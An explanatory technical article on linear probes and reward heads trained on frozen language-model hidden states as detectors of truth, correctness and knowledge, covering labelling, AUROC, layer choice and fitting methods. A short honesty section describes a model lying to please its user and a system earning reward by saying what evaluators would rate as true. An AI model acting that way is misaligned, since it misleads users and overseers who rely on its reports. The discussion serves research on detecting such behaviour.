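# Linear probes and reward heads on frozen language models as detectors of truth and knowledge

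## What a trained head on a frozen model is

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small separate function, called a head, to turn hidden states into a different score, such as how likely it is that the model has learned a fact or that an answer is right. If the model's own weights (the billions of numbers set by its training) stay fixed while the head is trained, the model is called a frozen backbone. Training a head this way takes little compute, since a few thousand new weights can be enough. It is much harder to tell whether an accurate head detects the model's knowledge or only something correlated with it.

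### One question through the model

Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The version that people chat with is instruction-tuned, meaning that Meta pretrained it on text and then trained it further to follow requests in a chat format. When a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?", software therefore puts the question into that format before the model receives it. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, special markers open and close each turn and name the speaker, and the prompt ends with a header that announces the assistant's turn.

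A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or markers. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and each one has its own starting vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, a layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from the same token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has gathered at that position. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line, where *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l*:

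*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

That vector, for one token at one layer, is called a hidden state. A 30-token prompt produces 960 of them, one per token at each of 32 layers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "What" cannot depend on "Australia". The hidden state at the last token can depend on the whole prompt, and the model has to produce the first word of the answer from that position, so it is a natural place to look for signs of whether the model has an answer.

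After layer 32, the model rescales the last hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix. This gives 128,000 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question may yield "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on another. The software then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

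### Where the head attaches and what freezing does

The simplest head takes one hidden state *h*, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, and adds the results and a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A head whose *w* and *b* are trained to predict a label, such as known or unknown, is a linear probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,097 trainable parameters. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran the model once on each of 5,000 questions about facts from Arabic Wikipedia, kept the hidden state of the last prompt token, and fitted a separate probe at every layer. The probes needed no generated answer, and the best one was at layer 16, halfway up the model.

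A reward head does similar arithmetic to give an answer a single score, which developers use to rank answers or to train a model. The head takes its input at the end of a text that contains the question followed by the answer. In the standard design, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a layer with one output replaces the layer that produced the logits. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the score as a weight vector times the rescaled final hidden state, plus a constant. For our question, such a head would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" separate scores. Whether to freeze the backbone is a separate choice.

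Some heads are bigger. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) uses the hidden states of all layers at every token, with one output for the reward and one for how much each token should count. On a model with Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions, this head has about 262,000 weights. *IntelliAsk* (2026) places small Transformer networks on pooled hidden states from the last 50 output tokens of a frozen model. A bigger head can do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the backbone.

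Training computes a gradient for each adjustable weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. This calculation ordinarily runs backwards from the output through every layer. With a frozen backbone it stops at the head's input, so training changes only *w* and *b*, leaving the other eight billion weights fixed. The model therefore gives the same answers after the head's training as before it, and the head can use only what was already in the hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied this method to image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers, which take a reading without altering what they measure.

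A model described as frozen may still have been changed before or during the head's training, though. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) trains five linear heads on a frozen backbone, but only after a first stage that adapts the backbone (Qwen3, in two sizes) to scoring answers, using 95,017 training pairs. The heads' success is therefore evidence about the adapted model, and only weak evidence about the original Qwen3. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) is a milder case. It compares a frozen model with a fully trained one on a task about the roles that words play in a sentence, and treats the gap as a measure of what training had to add. Even the frozen version has trainable token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from. This is reasonable because the input contains a separator that the model had never seen used in that role, but it means that training also changed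 parameters below the head.

### True, correct, known, honest

Four properties are easy to run together when people describe what a head detects.

| Property | What has it | What settles it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement | The facts | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
| Correctness | An answer to a question | Agreement with a reference answer | "Canberra" |
| Knowledge | A model, about a fact | How often its sampled answers are correct | Seven of eight samples name Canberra |
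| Honesty | A model, in what it asserts | Agreement with its own belief | A model that takes Sydney for the capital, and says so |

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, study only the first. They do not count a question followed by a bare answer as having a truth value. They also set aside compliance, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model gives one. The sentence is then false, but the model has done what the user wanted.

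A model can give a correct answer without knowing the fact, so knowledge has to be judged over many answers. Aijaz and colleagues draw eight answers per question and call a fact known if at least 75% are correct, unknown if fewer than 25% are, and weak in between. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" once. The "Canberra" answer is correct, but the fact counts as unknown under this rule.

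Whether a model is honest also depends on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody presses it to lie, and compares that with its answer under pressure. A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney is honest but wrong if it believes so, and lying if it believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney to please its user. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accurate beliefs and at −0.60 with honesty, so a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty. Belief is also hard to determine, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true. Training a head on reference answers provides no labels for the model's belief.

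### Measuring a head with AUROC

The usual measure of how well a head separates two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

Suppose a probe scores six facts. The three that the model knows get 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and the three it does not know get 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. Pairing each known fact with each unknown one makes nine pairs. The known fact scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

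AUROC measures only how the scores order the examples. Adding 10 to all six scores would leave it unchanged, but a user who treats every score above zero as "known" would then accept everything. The result also depends on the mix of examples. The best Llama probe of Aijaz and colleagues reached 0.953, but they compared known facts only with facts that the model missed in all eight samples, and left out everything in between. Including those facts would probably make the test harder.

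A head with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms when one group is rare. For Llama 3.1 8B, 93% of the Arabic-language questions in the collection were unknown. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 930 unknown and 70 known. A head with a cut-off that accepts 90% of the known questions and 10% of the unknown ones would accept 63 known questions and 93 unknown ones.

### From probing classifiers to the value head

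Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the technique to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. Other researchers soon did the same with the hidden states of translation systems. They wanted to find out what an opaque network had learned, and if a probing classifier predicted a property well, they took that as a sign that the network had learned something about the property.

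Alain and Bengio's work on images complicates that reading. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, because they are computed from them, but they can make that information easier for a linear function to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. A probe may also do well on a network that has learned nothing. When they probed a small network before any training, its random layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

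In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic added a "value head" beside the model's usual output and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They worked mostly with pretrained models that had no instruction tuning. For each question in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which in effect set the target at two thirds. The head made its prediction at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer.

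On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion weights) reached an AUROC of 0.864. Its prediction also changed with context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question. A head can rank questions well and still give inaccurate probabilities. After training on trivia alone, the head reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic questions, but its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.194. Including arithmetic in the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042.

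Kadavath and colleagues updated the whole model together with the value head instead of freezing it, so gradients could reshape the hidden states until the label became easy to predict from them. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to forecast its own success, but not that the forecast was already present in the hidden states before this training. The frozen probes of Aijaz and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

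### The label and the property

A head can predict a label only if some feature of its input correlates with that label, but this feature may not be the property the label names. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their own head might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than anything specific to the model.

One test used two models of 12 billion weights, A and B, pretrained on different data, and trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences were small, which suggests that much of what the heads had learned was how hard a question is for both models.

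Frozen probes have this problem too. Aijaz and colleagues found that the facts one model lacks are largely the same ones other models lack. Using one model's list of missing facts to predict another's gave a precision of 0.76 to 0.99. A head that learned only which facts language models generally lack would therefore do well on any one of them. Popularity alone, measured in page views, gave an AUROC of at most 0.60, so the probe relies on more than popularity. But page views are a crude measure of how often a fact appears in training data.

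When answers are labeled correct or incorrect by keyword overlap, a head can learn what the answers look like, because overlap depends partly on their appearance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines probes that seem to predict whether a model's written conclusions are correct by this test. On new data, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, did about as well (0.870) as the hidden states (0.856).

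Careful grading removes that fault but not the deeper problem that labels record what graders believe, which may be false. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training on behavioural feedback alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is accurate. A system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would rate as true earns the same reward as one that reports its beliefs. The theorem does not apply directly to a head, which also uses hidden states, but the same ambiguity remains. If the graders all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, a head that matched their labels perfectly would be scoring agreement with the graders rather than truth.

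## Labelling answers and facts for training

A head learns whatever separates the examples with one label from the examples with the other, so the choice of examples limits what it can detect. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Correctness Is a Direction* by computing two scoring directions from the same frozen models. For the first, they took the hidden states of questions followed by the correct answer and subtracted those of the same questions with no answer. For the second, they subtracted the hidden states of the questions followed by wrong answers instead. They then used each direction to choose among the options of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. On Gemma-2-2B, the first direction chose correctly 27.6% of the time, little better than guessing among four options, because it had mostly captured the presence of an answer, right or wrong. The second chose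 correctly 66.5% of the time. The two directions almost coincided at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, so the choice of what to subtract does not always matter, but people building a head cannot rely on this.

Researchers get labels in three main ways. They write true and false statements to get labels for truth, grade the model's answers to get labels for correctness, or ask the model each question many times and label the fact to get labels for knowledge.

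### Written statements and plausible falsehoods

The easiest way to produce labelled statements is to fill a template with entries from a table. The True-False dataset, which Azaria and Mitchell released in 2023, contains the true statement that hydrogen has an atomic number of 1. Swapping in a random number yields the false statement that it has an atomic number of 34. The labels are reliable, but Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) point out several weaknesses in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* Random swaps often produce absurd statements, such as that a zebra gets around by flying, and a head could do well by telling absurd sentences from sensible ones. The table also contains facts that the backbone never learned, and training on these labels pushes the head to find information that the backbone may not have.

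Servedio and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, to make the false sentences harder to tell from true ones. They filled each template with every alternative value in the dataset and measured the perplexity of the resulting sentences under the model being studied. If the true sentence was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact, assuming the model did not know it. Otherwise they drew a false sentence from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the most plausible.

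Their head was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and they always tested it on a topic that was missing from its training data. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, heads trained on the original statements averaged 0.83 accuracy on other original statements and scored 0.74 on the plausible falsehoods. Training on plausible falsehoods raised the second score to 0.77. Absurd sentences therefore account for some of the original accuracy, but most of it remains when plausible falsehoods replace them.

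The larger drop came when Servedio and colleagues switched to answers the model had written itself. They asked Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. Average accuracy at layer 16 was 0.59. This is a severe test because the model is unsure about these questions, and because each one has both right and wrong answers, so recognizing a hard question does not help. But the switch changed the subjects, style and difficulty all at once, so the drop does not show that generated text alone causes it. Llama 2 is also an old model. Still, the result shows that a head's accuracy on written statements cannot be quoted as its accuracy on a model's answers.

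### Natural and induced errors

Some researchers produce errors on purpose because waiting for a model to make mistakes takes time. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, includes a method that edits a response by swapping a name, changing a number or flipping a negation. The edit determines the label, so nobody has to check facts. A head trained this way may learn to detect edits, which are not much like the errors a model makes on its own.

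Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared natural errors with induced ones. Their benchmark tests whether reward models prefer an accurate answer to three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers were natural errors, and others came from models instructed by a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to make subtle factual mistakes. Reward models found the benchmark hardest when all the wrong answers were natural, which suggests that induced errors are easier to spot. Malik and colleagues still included both kinds, 213 natural and 269 induced, because natural errors alone gave them too few examples.

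Induced errors make a benchmark easier, but they can do more harm in training data. If every wrong answer comes from a model instructed to make mistakes, a head can learn to detect signs of that instruction instead of learning to detect wrong answers. At a minimum, researchers should remove the instruction from the prompt before recording the hidden states.

### Grading what the model wrote

Identifying a model's natural errors requires a grader, and simple graders make mistakes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained its probes on labels that count "true" as wrong when the reference answer is "yes", and that count as incorrect any answer the grader could not parse. Graders can also be too lenient. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, replacing keyword overlap with the verdicts of two language-model judges cut the share of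 strictly correct conclusions from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which features predicted correctness.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a strict grader can limit the gains from training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. Accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.1% when the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and to 46.4% when a language model judged whether the meaning matched. That judge agreed with human graders on 92% of 200 answers and accepted none that they had rejected. Yang and colleagues trained the whole model, but a head trained on exact matches would also receive many correct answers labeled as wrong.

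Refusals and requests for clarification are a separate problem because they are neither correct nor false. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. Every refusal was on a question about something later than the model's training data. A two-way grader would group these refusals with the wrong answers, but a linear probe on the hidden state before the first word of the answer separated the two with an AUROC of 0.944. A head trained on the merged labels would therefore score better by detecting upcoming refusals. When Kazei dropped refusals from the evaluation of Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe kept about 83% of its advantage over features of the question text, so refusals explained only a small part of that advantage.

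The proportion of such replies also varies between datasets. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained heads on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA. The string-matching grader marked every such request as incorrect, so the "incorrect" label covered a different mix of replies in the test data than in the training data.

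Human graders can also mislabel answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination and overconfidence, two raters agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for missing information as incorrect when the study's rules called for "abstained". A review of 468 replies moved 247 of them to the right category. Raters who agree may be applying the same wrong rule. It is safest to label refusals and clarification requests separately from the start and leave them out when training a head for correctness.

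### Known, weak and unknown

To label facts as known, weak or unknown, Aijaz and colleagues sample their eight answers per question in the model's usual chat format, with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.7). They exclude any question for which fewer than half the samples are valid, meaning that the model finished or at least gave some answer. The thresholds of 75% for known and 25% for weak apply only to the valid samples. A hedged answer never counts as correct, even when it contains the right name.

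Three invented questions show how the rule works.

| Question | Samples | Share correct | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Harlow Bridge open? | 6 correct, 2 wrong | 6/8 = 75% | Known |
| Who founded the Tessaly Observatory? | 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 "I'm not sure, perhaps Ida Brandt" (the right name) | 5/8 = 62.5% | Weak |
| Which river runs through Orvelle? | 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 cut off with no answer | 1/6 ≈ 17% | Unknown |

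The observatory would have been known if the hedged answer had counted. The river is unknown even though the model named it once.

Labels near a threshold depend heavily on chance. If a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time, eight samples will include at least six right answers in 68% of draws. With six as the threshold, two separate draws would give the fact the same label only 56% of the time. When Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new samples from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known facts kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Almost no facts moved between known and unknown, with one unknown fact in 1,814 becoming known. The instability of the weak label is a good reason to leave weak facts out of the training data.

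Some purposes need fewer than eight samples. When a single sampled answer is wrong, labeling the fact unknown matches the eight-sample label 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 88% if every fact is labeled unknown. One sample cannot separate known from weak, because its share of correct answers is always zero or 100%. Among facts that eight samples labeled known or weak, one sample gave the same label in only 57% to 79% of cases, and four samples did so in 88% to 94%. Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest sampling every fact once and sampling more only where the first answer is correct, which reduces the work of labeling by a factor of two to three or more.

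A retest cannot reveal grading mistakes, because the grader repeats them. Aijaz and colleagues grade by looking for the reference answer, or an accepted variant of it, in the model's text. In a pilot with 200 English questions, adding the variants raised the number of known facts from 6 to 30. Even with the variants, the grader's error rate, measured against a language-model judge, ranged from 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Most of the errors were correct answers marked wrong, so some facts labeled unknown are actually weak or known.

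Llama 3.1 8B hedged in at least one of its eight answers on 51.5% of the unknown facts in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those in English. A head that separates known from unknown facts may therefore be detecting that the model is about to hedge in some of the Arabic cases. A hedged answer contained the right one for at most 0.21% of unknown facts, so hedging hardly affects the labels themselves.

### Does unknown mean absent?

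Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack the facts classed as unknown, rather than merely failing to recall them. For 91% to 98% of these facts, depending on the model, none of the eight samples contained the right answer. Their probe could also identify the facts as unknown from the hidden state. The unknown facts were largely the same across model families, as they would be if the training texts had rarely mentioned them.

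Each argument leaves room for doubt. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time will miss it in all eight samples 92% of the time. The hidden state might encode a failure to retrieve a stored fact just as well as the absence of that fact. The overlap between models was high partly because the sets were large, and it was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that some facts may be stored but irrecoverable, and say that the difference between these and absent facts has no practical importance.

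Yang and colleagues found that some such facts can be recovered. They sampled 128 answers to each question from three models of seven or eight billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, and selected the Natural Questions items for which no sample was correct. After reinforcement learning on other questions, the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly when always choosing the most probable next token. The models could not have learned the answers during this training, because Yang and colleagues had removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. Some of the recovered answers may be better guesses, but it is hard to explain them all that way. With 256 samples per question, the original models came close to the trained ones, which suggests that they could already produce many of the right answers, but with low probability.

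The finding shows that a model can hold an answer it never produced, but not that most unknown facts are recoverable. After training, the models still got between 87% and 94% of the zero-hit questions wrong. Training also brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B knows few of the Arabic Wikipedia facts, so they may be more like SimpleQA than Natural Questions, and Aijaz and colleagues could be right about most of them.

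An "unknown" label is best read as meaning that the model rarely produces the answer when asked in a particular way. Changing how the model is asked can change the label. When Aijaz and colleagues let Gemma-4-12B reason before answering, the share of Arabic facts labelled known rose from 6.5% to 9.0%. A head trained on these labels can help decide when to look something up, but its success does not show that the facts it scores as unknown are missing from the weights.

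### Balancing and splitting the data

If 93% of facts are unknown, a head that gives every fact the same score will be 93% accurate at a suitable cut-off. Researchers therefore usually train on equal numbers of each label. The labels should also be balanced within any group that could help predict them. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer of the facts are labelled known in Arabic than in English, so in an unbalanced sample the head could use the question's language to predict the label. Aijaz and colleagues avoided this by taking 1,250 known and 1,250 unknown facts in each language. Bhandari and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers, and kept at most one of each per question in their test sets so that no question counted too heavily. They also appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the head to predict whether that word was correct, so that neither the answer nor the word alone predicted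 the label.

The test data must be separate from the training data, and randomly splitting the answers does not achieve this. If four answers to a question are in the training set and four are in the test set, a head can identify the question and reproduce its training label. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that answer formats and cues to difficulty can also leak between the sets, even when the answers are worded differently. All answers to a question should therefore be on the same side of the split, including when the split is used to choose a layer or a cut-off.

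Sometimes related questions, as well as answers to the same question, have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. A small neural network on Llama's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split, but 0.765 when all questions about each scientist stayed together. Another method in the same comparison barely changed (0.917 and 0.908), so how much a random split inflates the score depends on how readily a head picks up details of particular people.

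Leakage can also make a head look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe gave the test example the label of its training counterpart. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 when the split kept pairs together.

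Grouping answers by question also matters for error bars, because several answers to one question provide less independent evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, giving 73 pairs from only 43 questions. Its probe's AUROC on these pairs is 0.740, but the 95% interval, computed with questions as the unit, is 0.636 to 0.831.

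## Fitting a linear probe to hidden states

Anyone fitting a linear probe to labelled examples has to choose which token's hidden state to use, which layer to take it from, how to compute the weights and where to set the cut-off. The choice of token alone can change the AUROC by more than 0.1.

### Choosing the token

A probe that predicts whether the model knows a fact usually takes the hidden state at the last prompt token, so that the score is available before the model writes anything. Such a probe cannot grade answers, because that hidden state is the same whether the model goes on to answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", and both answers get the same score. A probe for correctness has to use hidden states from the answer itself.

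Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely, dropped the refusals and trained linear probes at different tokens. The probes gave the best results at the last token of the exact answer, the part that would make the reply wrong if it changed. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford".

| Token | Mistral 7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, math |
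|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On trivia, Mistral's hidden state at the end of the question predicted correctness better than its hidden state at the end of the reply. A probe can therefore predict correctness fairly well by detecting which questions the model can answer, without using the reply.

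Finding the exact answer takes extra work, which Orgad and colleagues did by prompting another model to extract it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the last token of the first sentence, which is easier to find. Models often answer in the first sentence and then ramble. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, Llama 3.1 8B named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit. Moving to the end of the first sentence improved every detection method that Wang and colleagues tried. The improvement was much larger for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence.

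For written statements, Marks and Tegmark use the hidden state at the final full stop. When they used the last word instead, the hidden states sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

A probe fitted at one token may fail at another. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained non-linear heads at that word, then applied the heads at the end of the answer itself. The AUROC was 0.70 on Gemma-2-2B but indistinguishable from chance on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B.

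### Choosing the layer

The standard procedure is to fit a probe at every layer, keep the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and evaluate it on test data not used to choose it. This takes little compute because one run of the backbone produces the hidden states of all layers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports scoring every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds.

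The best layer is usually at or somewhat past the middle. Aijaz and colleagues found it at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 33 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B and 39 of 60 in Gemma-4-31B. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, also supports this, since its detection performance fell significantly without layers 15 to 28 of a model with about 40.

Probes do badly on the earliest layers at the last prompt token because the chat format ends every prompt in the same way. Before the first layer, the vector at that position is identical for every question, and the probes of Aijaz and colleagues scored about 0.5 there. Attention has to bring in the content of the question, and the model has to retrieve what it associates with the subject, before a probe at that position can do better.

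The decline towards the output is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe its hidden states. It peaks in the middle layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. They suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late one reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares its next token. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the layer at the middle peak gave an average AUROC of 0.725 over five question-answering datasets, against 0.684 for the layer with the highest dimension overall.

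Their rule chooses a layer without labels, but training a probe requires labels anyway. Choosing the layer by the probe's validation loss did equally well on Llama (0.725) and almost as well on Mistral (0.846 against 0.853). The rule had a clearer advantage on summaries, scoring 0.771 on Mistral against 0.712 for validation loss.

How much the layer matters depends on the data. Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.952 from the best layer, 0.941 from the middle one and 0.918 from the last. Averaging the probes of the five best layers gave 0.954. The middle layer is therefore a reasonable default. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, a poor selection rule lowered Llama's average to 0.603.

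The best score among 32 layers is slightly too high because it partly reflects luck. Lee and colleagues did the whole selection using only the training data, tested on the remaining data, and estimated this bias at no more than 0.010.

### Three ways to compute the weights

The coordinates of a hidden state vary on very different scales. Researchers therefore often standardize them before fitting the probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training data alone.

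Logistic regression is the most common way to fit the probe. It turns the score into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

and looks for the *w* and *b* that minimize the average of −log *p* over the positive examples and −log(1 − *p*) over the negative ones. A confident mistake costs the most.

Difference of means needs no optimization. If *μ*₁ is the average hidden state of the positive examples and *μ*₀ that of the negative ones, the weights are

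*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for noise:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse amounts to dividing by the covariance, so directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label get less weight. Bhandari and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The squared terms then cancel, and the log-odds of the positive class are exactly *w* · *h* + *b*, with

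*b* = −½(*μ*₁ · Σ⁻¹*μ*₁ − *μ*₀ · Σ⁻¹*μ*₀) + log(*π*₁/*π*₀)

where *π*₁ and *π*₀ are the shares of the two classes. Under the same assumption, logistic regression arrives at the same weights given enough data.

LDA's weakness is that it has to estimate Σ. With 4,096 coordinates, that means estimating about 8.4 million separate numbers, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors. For Llama 3.2 3B, Bhandari and colleagues calculated that if the true variance were 1 in every direction, estimates from 20,000 examples would range from 0.37 to 1.94, while estimates from 1.2 million would range from 0.90 to 1.10. Using the full training set raised LDA's AUROC on trivia by 0.054. People with less data can use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix.

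Marks and Tegmark point out a drawback of logistic regression. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the hidden states, and another feature, such as the topic, varies along a direction that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the topic. This helps on data similar to the training data, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. LDA does the same, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. The difference of means is therefore better for studying or altering the direction itself, and the other two methods are better for only detecting the label on similar data.

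### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates. Hidden states for known facts average (1, 1), and those for unknown facts average (0, 0). In both groups the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The group means differ by one unit on each coordinate, but the first coordinate is much noisier.

The difference of means is *w* = (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the coordinates. Known facts average 2 and unknown facts average 0, and the variance within each group is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The gap between the scores of a random known fact and a random unknown one therefore averages 2 and has a variance of 8.5. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

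AUROC = Φ(2 / √8.5) = Φ(0.69) ≈ 0.75

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

LDA divides each weight by the variance of its coordinate, so *w* = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). The average scores are now 4.25 apart. The variance within each group is 0.25² × 4 + 4² × 0.25, which happens to be 4.25 again, so

AUROC = Φ(4.25 / √8.5) = Φ(1.46) ≈ 0.93

The second coordinate alone would give 0.92. The difference of means does worse than that because it adds the noisy coordinate at full weight.

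Standardizing first would raise the difference of means to 0.92 as well, since the coordinates here are independent. In real hidden states they are correlated, and standardizing doesn't remove the correlations. When Bhandari and colleagues made LDA ignore the correlations, its validation AUROC fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65, depending on the model and layer.

### Setting a cut-off and checking the probabilities

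A cut-off turns the score into a decision, and where to set it depends on which mistakes are worse. A common approach is to choose the share of positives the probe must catch, then find the cut-off that achieves it on validation data. In the worked example, a cut-off that accepts 90% of the known facts also accepts 62% of the unknown ones under the difference of means, but 22% under LDA. Small gains in AUROC can matter. When Lee and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 90% of hallucinations, going from the middle layer (AUROC 0.941) to their five-layer average (0.954) removed 15% to 20% of the false alarms.

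If users will treat the output as a probability, the builder also has to check its calibration by grouping validation examples by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its examples that are positive. A probe trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts will usually be poorly calibrated when one label is rare in use.

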